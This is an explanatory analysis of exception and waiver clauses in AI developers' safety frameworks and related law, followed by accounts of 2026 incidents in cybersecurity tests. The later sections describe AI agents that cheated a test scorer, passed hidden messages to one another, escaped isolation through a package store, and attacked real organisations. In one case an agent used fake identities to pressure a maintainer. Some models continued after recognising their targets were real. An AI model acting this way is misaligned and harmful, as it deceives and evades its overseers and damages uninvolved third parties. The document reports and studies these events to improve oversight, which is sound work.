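Many older systems will have even longer to comply. A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements begin to apply does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. If a provider has lawfully supplied a single unit by then, it can keep selling the same model under the same exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. If the invented police force had bought a model that first went on sale in November 2027, it would not have needed Article 46 in March 2028. The exemption gives providers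 a reason to deliver a first unit before the requirements apply, and it could easily cover more systems than Article 46.

A use of Article 46 before December 2027 would be surprising, because there is so little to be exempted from before then. Countries with the necessary law could already be using the Article 5 procedure. Evidence of its use should appear in the Commission's annual reports, which must draw on national figures for the number of authorisation decisions and their results. But the Act does not require separate figures for emergencies, so even a complete report might not show how often police used a system before requesting authorisation. The only report that Article 46 itself requires is a notice to the Commission and the other member states, and it does not require anyone to publish that notice.

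## Exceptions in AI developers' safety frameworks, 2023 to 2026

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models manage severe risks from them largely under rules they wrote and published themselves, called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on the frameworks for their laws, so the wording of an exception clause can now help decide whether a company has broken the law.

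Under a typical framework, the developer tests a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. A model that crosses a set threshold needs stronger safeguards before release. The developer may want an exception if the safeguards aren't ready, if a trusted customer needs the model without them, or if a less careful rival has made them seem pointless.

### Anthropic's interim measures

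The 2023 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had an emergency clause. Version 2.2 (2025) has no general emergency clause, and its main exception covers safeguards that are not ready in time. The policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels. A model needs the third level, ASL-3, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological, chemical or similar weapons. ASL-3 has one standard for preventing misuse and another for preventing theft of the model.

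Normally, Anthropic's staff must show in a written Safeguards Report that the protections work, for instance by reporting that testers posing as attackers could not consistently get dangerous help. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decide. Before going ahead with the model, they share the decision and the report with the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

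If a model needs ASL-3 and Anthropic can't implement it immediately, the same two executives may approve temporary substitutes, called interim measures. These must provide "the same level of assurance" as ASL-3 but be faster or simpler to set up. Anthropic might block certain answers, switch to a less capable model for a sensitive subject, or make its automated monitoring more sensitive. To prevent theft, it might keep the model on an isolated network. The executives must share their plan with the Board and the Trust, but neither body has to approve it.

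If no interim measure is good enough, Anthropic must withdraw the model and offer a weaker one until the misuse standard is met. If the problem is security, it must delete the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It also promised not to train models of comparable or greater capability until the security standard was in place. Anthropic expected to need these restrictions rarely. They are a good incentive to find a substitute, but they also discourage the executives from admitting that a substitute is too weak.

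A crude measure can meet the "same level of assurance" test. A model that refuses every question about viruses may be safer than one with a carefully tuned filter, though biologists will find it less useful. But the clause does not require a Safeguards Report for an interim measure, so the executives could approve it on less evidence. A reader made this point in a comment on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a LessWrong discussion of the October 2024 version, which had the same test. The reader added that the clause seemed to permit "more or less indefinite deployment" under interim measures.

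Anthropic set no time limit or review date for the temporary safeguards, though it promised to re-approve the permanent ones at least once a year. Long use of a temporary safeguard does no harm if it gives the same assurance as the permanent ones. But people who choose one in a hurry may overrate it, and a compulsory review after a few weeks would limit the damage.

One of the policy's two smaller exceptions allows Anthropic to give trusted users a version of a model with reduced safeguards if other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and secure access, provide "equivalent levels of assurance". Anthropic must set the criteria in advance, but the clause has no end date for a user's access.

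The other exception concerns fine-tuning, where a customer trains a model further on its own data. Anthropic filters the data for harmful material and checks that the resulting model still behaves safely. It can disable these protections in a "very limited number" of individually negotiated cases, which it considers only if the risk is extremely low and company personnel are involved. The policy doesn't specify who approves the exception, what replaces the protections or when the exception ends. The low risk justifies some of this informality, but a short record would still help if the risk was misjudged.

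Anthropic's non-binding security plans of October 2024 would give employees only temporary access to model weights, with the fewest permissions needed, and would require a stated justification and another employee's approval. The same approach would suit an interim measure.

### Departures from the rules

Unlike a departure, which breaks the framework, an exception follows it. Suppose a developer has copied Anthropic's 2025 clause into its own framework and learns that a released model can help novices make a nerve agent. Tests show that blocking all chemistry questions stops at least as many attacks as the full safeguards would, and the chief executive and the safety officer approve the block the next day. The framework allows this exception.

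The company has departed from its framework if only the chief executive signs or if the tests show that the block is weaker, even if nobody is harmed. If the board deletes the requirement on Wednesday, it still applies to what the company did on Monday and Tuesday.

Anthropic has admitted to real departures, though minor ones. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) keeps the results of an October 2024 review that found four cases in which it had not met the full letter of its first policy:

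- It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of model autonomy without updating the policy, which was ambiguous on whether it had to.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.
- Tests in one subject were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required.

Anthropic judged that each case posed minimal risk and explained that the three extra days had produced better tests. That may well be true, but the policy had no clause for a late test, so nobody had approved the delay as an exception. Anthropic then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Koch's scheme for engineering projects would permit this, because the new interval applied only to later tests. A one-off extension of a week would have solved the same problem without doubling the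 interval for every future model.

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, staff can report a suspected breach anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about that officer's conduct go to a board member. The officer must promptly tell the Board about any breach that poses a material risk, but minor breaches can wait for a quarterly summary. Anthropic also promised to periodically release information about internal reports of possible breaches, and to hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it had followed the policy's main procedures.

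The officer's role in this procedure is difficult because the same person approves interim measures, interprets ambiguous rules and receives complaints that someone has broken those rules. Anthropic partly fixed this in 2026. Staff can now also report to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer, and the Board hears every quarter about all reports, including unsubstantiated ones.

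### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten as version 3.0 in February 2026, has no clause on interim measures. Such a clause is less necessary now because Anthropic also dropped most of the fixed requirements to which the old one allowed exceptions. The company now separates what it plans to do itself from what it believes the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to following the industry recommendations even if other developers do not.

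Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that describes the safeguards in place. The company must keep to that description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in the next report. This rule doesn't require advance approval or a substitute measure for a deviation. Anthropic should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that ongoing changes don't significantly increase the risk, but this expectation doesn't cover temporary changes. If staff switched off a filter for two weeks just after one report, the public might not learn of it for almost six months.

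These reports do have an advantage over a list of approved waivers, because they also cover deviations that nobody approved. In its August 2026 report, for example, Anthropic disclosed that its contractors' platforms lacked bioweapon classifiers, a gap that a list of waivers would have left out.

The rewrite also changed the default from pausing to continuing. According to GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Continuing without them would have required an exception. Version 3.0 commits the company to delay its most capable models in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and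 Anthropic's own protection is weaker than theirs. Neither commitment applies if Anthropic has no significant lead and some of those competitors can't make the argument, which is probably the most likely case.

Review by the Board and the Trust became stricter in one respect. Both must explicitly approve the Risk Report if a comparison with other developers' risks plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. Under the 2025 clause on interim measures, the executives only had to share their plan with the two bodies.

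Anthropic made three smaller updates in the spring. Version 3.1 clarified that the company may choose to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.2 let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewer. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic mentioned no new exception clause in its summaries of these versions. Both Anthropic and OpenAI adopted further rules after the incidents of July 2026.

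### Who decides at OpenAI

The first version of OpenAI's framework (OpenAI, 2023) allowed a model's release only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and its further development only if that risk was "high" or lower. The limit on development did not apply to work that made a model safer.

The same document had a "fast-track" for severe risks that developed rapidly. The team that tests models could ask the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts from across the company, to handle its report urgently, and the group's chair would work with management on an immediate response. This process could bring in a safeguard sooner, but it did not remove one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps the fast-track in nearly the same form.

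Under both versions, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone they designate, makes the final decision. Leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without their advice. The board can reverse a decision, and in 2025 its Safety and Security Committee had this oversight role.

OpenAI's 2023 framework promised that the board would receive the relevant documents without having to ask. The 2025 version drops that promise, so the committee may not learn of a decision it could reverse. It can still demand reports and must have "visibility into processes".

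Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "High" threshold must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. Leadership may disagree with the group about whether the safeguards are sufficient, but it may not release a model whose safeguards it considers insufficient. Its authority is therefore not quite a power to grant waivers. However, OpenAI gives no number for "sufficiently", so outsiders would find it hard to tell a waiver from an optimistic judgement of residual risk.

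OpenAI's 2025 framework lets any employee raise concerns about breaches, and the company promises to investigate and take proportionate corrective action. Unlike Anthropic's policy, the framework's section on breaches does not require anyone to notify the board or publish information about them.

### When a rival is less careful

Both companies' 2025 documents let them lower their safeguards in response to another developer's actions. Under a footnote in Anthropic's, the company might lower its requirements if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangers the world. The reason given is that Anthropic's share of the added risk would be small. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. The footnote is attached to the rule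 on changing the policy, so the Board would presumably have to approve the change and consult the Trust.

OpenAI's clause is stricter. The company must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has actually developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own requirements only if three conditions hold:

- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
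- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support this claim.

Both clauses assume that a safeguard achieves little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, which is partly true. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival's stop 80%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stop only 85% and still be more protective than the rival. The change would make no difference if attackers used only the rival's model.

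But an attacker who fails with the rival's model may try OpenAI's next. If the two sets of safeguards fail independently, an attacker who tries each model once succeeds 20.8% of the time before the change (1 − 0.80 × 0.99) and 32% after it (1 − 0.80 × 0.85). The overall risk rises by about half, so OpenAI could not honestly claim to meet the first condition. That condition is the main constraint, because the third sets only a low minimum when the rival is very careless.

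A developer would also struggle to confirm what safeguards a rival uses, since companies keep many of the details secret. Neither clause requires the developer to restore its old safeguards after the rival improves or withdraws its model. An end date would solve this by forcing the developer to confirm the facts again.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the existing risk from other companies' models, among other factors. A rival's carelessness could therefore influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI having to acknowledge a change publicly.

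### The clauses compared

In the table, "absent" means that the framework contains nothing specific on that clause. The table includes the fast-track for comparison, although it is not an exception.

| Clause | Trigger | Substitute | Time limit | Approver | Higher review | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025: interim measures | ASL-3 needed but not ready | Same level of assurance | Absent | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust see the plan | Absent |
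| Anthropic, 2025: trusted users | User meets criteria set in advance | Equivalent assurance | Absent | Absent for individual users | Board and Trust see the Safeguards Report | Summary of the Safeguards Report |
| Anthropic, 2025: fine-tuning protections | Extremely low risk, with company personnel involved | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Anthropic, 2025: rival developer | Rival passes or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards | No technical measure; appeal to the US government | Absent | Board, as for any policy change | Trust consulted | Acknowledgement of overall risk; new policy text |
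| Anthropic, 2026: deviation from a Risk Report | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Board and Trust see the next report | Generally the next report |
| Anthropic, 2026: decision based on rivals' risks | Comparison plays a major role | Absent | Absent | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust must approve | Risk Report, with redactions |
| OpenAI, 2023: fast-track | Severe risk develops rapidly | Not needed, as no safeguard is removed | Absent | Leadership, with urgent advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Board may reverse | Absent |
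| OpenAI, 2025: rival developer | Confirmed rival system without comparable safeguards | Safeguards still stronger than the rival's | Absent | Not named; normally leadership | Board committee may reverse | Public acknowledgement |

None of the clauses in the table sets a date by which the exception must end or be renewed, whereas an airline must repair some broken equipment within three days. The two clauses with the strongest tests for a substitute, those for interim measures and trusted users, also let the company that wants the exception decide whether the substitute passes.

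### Twelve frameworks and the case for discretion

Vague wording is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 weighted criteria to compare 12 companies' frameworks with established risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 on each criterion would score 54%.

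The frameworks are weakest in areas that directly affect exceptions. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "acceptable" without giving them a measurable meaning. If a company has not defined the level of protection it needs, nobody can test whether a substitute is equivalent. Stelling and colleagues also object that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards rather than specify them in advance, so outsiders cannot assess them until the risk has arrived. Anthropic's policy gave examples of what its interim measures "might include" but did not fix any beforehand, so the same objection applies to them.

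The scores measure what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do, and reflect whether a commitment exists more than how good it is. The benchmark comes from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, so someone with a different idea of good risk management might rank the companies differently. Anthropic's score predates the company's 2026 rewrite of its framework.

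Developers have a serious case for discretion, because a company that must follow an outdated list of controls may spend its effort on the wrong protections. Anthropic found that requiring tests every three months led its teams to put the frequency of testing ahead of its quality, and that detailed testing methods could soon become outdated. It now considers a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to require a strong argument that a model is safe.

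Anthropic also argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) presented the changes as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure themselves against one another could lower their standards together.

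Technical uncertainty is a good reason to leave the choice of safeguard open, since nobody knows exactly which filter a model two years from now will need, but it doesn't explain the missing time limits and approvers. A company can require a second signature and a review after 30 days without knowing anything about future models. The study's results support this distinction. Combining the best practices on governance, such as who decides and who checks, would earn 75% of the possible score, compared with 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. Yet the median governance score was 20%, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

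### Exceptions under California and EU law

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risks, including those from models they use only internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

An exception that the framework clearly allows is probably not a violation, because the developer followed its published rules. In the invented nerve agent case, the company would be safe from a fine if both executives signed and the substitute passed its tests, but it could be fined if one signature was missing. If the framework allowed changes "as appropriate", a regulator would struggle to prove any violation.

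The law therefore gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. A precise clause protects the public better but also gives a regulator more to enforce. Anthropic's 2026 policy, for example, describes the targets in its safety roadmap as public goals rather than "hard commitments". Anthropic attributes its rewrite of the policy to competition, not the threat of fines, and a fine of this size would be a weak motive. A legislator who wanted clearer frameworks could require each exception clause to name an approver and a maximum duration.

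The maximum fine would depend heavily on how a court counts violations. Suppose a developer switches off a required filter on two models for 30 days without permission. A court might count one violation, two (one per model) or 60 (one per model per day), making the maximum fine $1 million, $2 million or $60 million.

The best-known frameworks may not be the legally enforced ones. According to Anthropic's 2026 policy, the company handles requirements such as SB 53's in separate compliance documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's official framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU. It covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the *Preparedness Framework* covers only disasters that cause thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

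OpenAI's legal framework has no rival-developer clause and no general procedure for waivers. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI may not deploy the model until it adds enough protection. A decision to lower safeguards under the *Preparedness Framework* would therefore still have to satisfy the legal framework. OpenAI judges for itself what is acceptable, but it must document its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. If someone monitored these conditions, they could work much like a waiver's revocation conditions.

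OpenAI can also change its safety framework. It promises to publish material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days, so a looser rule could apply for up to a month before the public learns of it. Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, which gives staff and outsiders a better chance to object.

The EU approach relies less on a company's own wording. The AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk (the risk of severe, large-scale harm). A provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. A generous exception clause that can excuse a company's conduct under SB 53 could itself be a defect under the Code if the framework no longer met those criteria.

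If OpenAI finds that it has not adhered to the Code, it promises to draft and carry out a remediation plan. This procedure corrects departures from the Code but does not authorize them. The company also describes some exceptions to its reporting duties under the Code. Every six months, it considers whether to update the safety report on its most capable models, but it sees no need for an update if, for example, it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This spares staff from writing a report that would soon be out of date, but a delay to the new model could leave the old report in place longer than intended.

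### What the accord's auditors may be able to check

Outside auditors could soon examine some of these decisions. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. It calls for each company to set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to assess whether those controls work, and have a board committee evaluate the auditor's reports, according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that the accord has no legal force and that its text says only that companies "should" do these things.

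The White House and the companies later agreed on dates, listed in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| By 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| By 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls in place; aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

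The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so an auditor who starts in December may have to begin with the company's own framework, which has loose exception clauses.

The planned controls are meant to ensure, among other things, that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor with access to system logs could check this fairly directly. Suppose the logs show that a developer's sandboxes had internet access 40 times in a quarter, and the company can produce a valid approval for 31. The other nine were either mistakes or departures from the rules, and the auditor can ask who knew about them. For the 31 approved cases, the auditor can check whether the right person signed before the access began and whether the substitute measures ran.

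Checking whether a substitute gave "the same level of assurance" is much harder. The auditor would have to attack both the normal safeguard and the substitute and compare the results, which requires technical skill and access to the model. Anthropic's yearly outside review covers only whether the company followed its procedures. An auditor who worked the same way could confirm that two executives had signed an interim measure but could not tell whether it stopped any attacks. An auditor also could not find that an exception had lasted too long if the framework set no limit.

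The auditor's independence is another open question, since each company hires its own. Anthropic's 2026 policy has useful criteria for the organisations that review its Risk Reports, which may not have a financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. Anthropic also asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. The published descriptions of the accord include no comparable rules and no duty to publish the audits. A board committee could still ask its auditor for a yearly count of exceptions, departures and exceptions older than 90 days, and publish the totals without revealing how any safeguard works.

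## Safeguards lifted for tests and vetted users: the record of 2026

AI developers and government testers often switch off a model's safeguards to measure how dangerous the model could be or to let a trusted user work without refusals. They then need another way to contain the risk, usually an isolated environment. That substitute failed in several cybersecurity tests between April and July 2026. The incident reports show more about how exceptions work in practice than the developers' policies do.

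### Why evaluators switch safeguards off

When a classifier blocks a request, testers can't tell whether the model could have carried it out. Suppose a model gets 100 hacking tasks, its classifier blocks 90 of them, and it solves five of the other ten. It scores 5%, but it might have solved half the tasks without the classifier. A developer that relied on the 5% score could choose safeguards too weak for an attacker who bypasses the classifier or steals the model.

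OpenAI gives this reason for removing its classifiers when it runs ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, goes further in some tests by giving the model internet access, because a human attacker would have it.

Testers also have to decide how many safeguards to remove. Besides a classifier, a commercial model usually has a system prompt (standing instructions it receives before each task) and safety training, which makes it less likely to attempt harmful actions. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company ran the hacking tests in question without its usual classifiers and monitoring but kept the models' safety training. In some other tests it uses "helpful-only" versions,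 which lack that training. Anthropic considers testing without the usual safeguards safe only if the test environment confines the model.

### Lighter restrictions for vetted users

Filters also obstruct people who have good reasons to ask about dangerous subjects. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem when it investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of words long. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to analyse the material. The model's cyber classifiers interfered with the analysis, presumably because the transcripts were full of hacking. OpenAI then let the investigators use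 the model without the classifiers, which METR called crucial for its work.

Companies that defend computer networks have a similar problem, since their staff may need to reproduce an attack to find out whether a flaw is dangerous. The general release of OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, refuses advanced cyber requests, but in September 2026 the company announced plans to offer less restrictive cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

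Anthropic's 2025 exemption for trusted users had no review date. A review date would be useful because a customer can change after vetting. A security firm that qualifies in January may have new owners by June, or may have passed its account to an unvetted contractor. The developer should also review the exemption when it releases a stronger model, since the same customer could then do more damage.

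### The Hugging Face breach

On 11 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking the ExploitGym test began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. By 13 July they had gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded private code and data. According to METR, about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

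OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked.

OpenAI's technical report makes it possible to reconstruct the state of each control.

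| Control | State during the test |
|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Off on purpose |
| System prompts and automatic review of risky actions, as in OpenAI's products | Absent |
| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning | Focused on internal coding work rather than research tests |
| Block on direct internet access | On and believed sufficient |
| Separation of agents from one another | Believed to be in place, but the agents shared a service through which they could leave messages |
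| General security monitoring | On; it raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July |

The block on internet access was therefore the main substitute for the missing classifiers, but OpenAI deliberately left a gateway through it. Agents need software packages for many tasks, so OpenAI let them use an internal package store that could fetch packages from outside. The invented company with the repair agent relied on a similar gateway, a proxy that allowed downloads from one registry. OpenAI's agents attacked the package store and used it to reach the internet. Anyone who approves a substitute like this should ask what an agent could do if it took control of the gateway.

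OpenAI had several chances to notice that the substitute was failing. During training runs in May, agents began leaving notes for one another in the store, and by 26 May some had reached the internet through it. An OpenAI team saw examples of both around that time. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the store. A security alert the next day led responders to the test, and they recognised that agents were using the store to exchange messages and move through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

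The volume of the agents' activity crashed the store on 4 July. Responders discovered the takeover the next day, rebuilt the store and closed the routes they knew about. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Within about a day, agents were on the internet again, and they then exploited another flaw in the store that nobody had known about.

The restart was in effect a renewal, with the classifiers still off and the isolation still dependent on the package store that agents had just taken over. The team had fixed the faults it had found but had little evidence of how many remained. A waiver for this test could have made any unapproved connection grounds for revocation. The run would then have ended on 27 June, and restarting it would have required an explanation of why the isolation would hold next time.

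Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says its incident response leaders did not grasp the importance of the agents' messages when they dealt with the crash. That is a partial excuse, because nobody had seen hundreds of agents cooperate in an attack before. But an agent leaving its permitted network is an easy event to define in advance, and responders can stop the test without understanding the agent's purpose.

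Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July, after an alert about a separate attack on its infrastructure.

The missing safeguards might have prevented the breach, since OpenAI reports that its product classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. But the classifiers would also have flagged the hacking that OpenAI had assigned, so the company could not have measured the models' ability with them on.

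OpenAI could perhaps have kept other safeguards. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it gave models the hacking tasks with the system prompt and supporting software from its products. Their tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task dropped by a factor of more than 100. The automatic reviewer, which checks an agent's riskier actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI examined. If models solve as many of the assigned tasks with these safeguards as without them, a test of hacking ability does not need to remove them.

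OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The company made these findings itself, when it already knew what to look for. METR did not check them. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, and METR notes only that the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish which safeguards were active and whether the developer's countermeasures would address the cause. For the Hugging Face breach, outsiders have good evidence of which safeguards were active, but only OpenAI's word that its countermeasures would address the cause.

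The choice of tasks also contributed to the risk. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had solved, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Removing tasks that appear impossible would therefore be an easy compensating control, but it would not be enough alone, since some agents with solvable tasks also joined in.

### The three organisations that Anthropic's models breached

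OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, and Anthropic began to search its own records two days later. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into an outside organisation's real systems. The incidents affected three organisations, and the earliest ones dated from April.

In each test, Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access and asked it to break into a fictional target. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were connected to the internet without either knowing. A model that came across a real company's website could easily treat it as part of the exercise. Three models were involved, and Anthropic describes how they behaved.

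| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real and did not stop on that basis |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's infrastructure | Wrote that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
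| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

Anthropic believes the safeguards on its released models would have blocked these actions. It had removed them, assuming isolation would replace them, but these environments were never isolated. OpenAI's agents had to defeat a control to reach the internet, whereas Anthropic's models used an open connection.

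A record listing "network isolation" as the substitute would have looked equally convincing in both cases. An approver can tell the difference only by asking for proof, such as a failed attempt, made just before the test, to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox.

Checking a sample of transcripts would have been a poor alternative. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Testing the connection could have revealed the fault before the first run. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published its account had not noticed the intrusions.

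Anthropic argues that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had false information about where they were. This argument is largely persuasive for the early part of each run. It is less persuasive for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that a system was real, and Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour by going to such lengths to publish its package.

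Anthropic is cautiously optimistic because the newest model was the only one that stopped. But this is only one case, from tests that Anthropic did not set up as a comparison, and the model had already broken into a company before it stopped. An approver should not count a model's good judgement as a substitute for isolation, particularly when the test gives the model false information.

### The UK institute's runs on the open internet

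From 25 to 28 July, AI agents in a test at AISI attacked real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models, each asked to solve a hacking challenge inside a simulated network. AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the person in charge to accept it, but that person refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

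Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These figures are weak evidence of how often either model would behave this way elsewhere. Most of the actions came from a single agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and files it left behind, so the runs were not independent.

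AISI's monitoring worked better than the monitoring in Anthropic's tests. A security alert on 28 July flagged traffic through an anonymity network, and within about an hour staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. However, the activity had by then been going on for up to three days. The alert came from general monitoring of AISI's systems, and nobody was watching the agents' actions with a tool that could block them.

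The most useful finding for anyone who grants waivers is that AISI had judged the risk of allowing internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models and, in its own words, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". If the permission had covered only those earlier models, Mythos 5 would have required a new decision.

AISI also had a recent reason to reconsider, because the runs began four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and attacked another company. A waiver can provide for immediate review if a serious incident occurs in a similar test elsewhere.

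The agents' instructions were also incomplete. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of scope, but it did not cover how they could use the open internet. In some runs, an error in the prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules. Clearer instructions might have helped, though some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

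AISI was also a vetted user. The developers let it disable their classifiers because it was a trusted testing partner, and nobody has suggested that its staff meant harm. Vetting addresses the risk that a person will misuse a model, but a classifier can also stop an agent from doing harm that its user never requested, and vetting does not replace that function. A security firm with an exemption would have the same problem if it gave an agent a difficult task and an internet connection. Its exemption should therefore require identity checks and either limits on the agent's network access or a monitor that can stop the agent.

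### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

A simulation lets testers observe the same behaviour without exposing strangers to it. On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra conducted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

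In OpenAI's own evaluations, by contrast, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both results could be true, because a model may break fewer rules across a broad range of work but more in a hard hacking task where attacking a third party could help it make progress. AISI's result is more relevant to a waiver that covers hacking tests.

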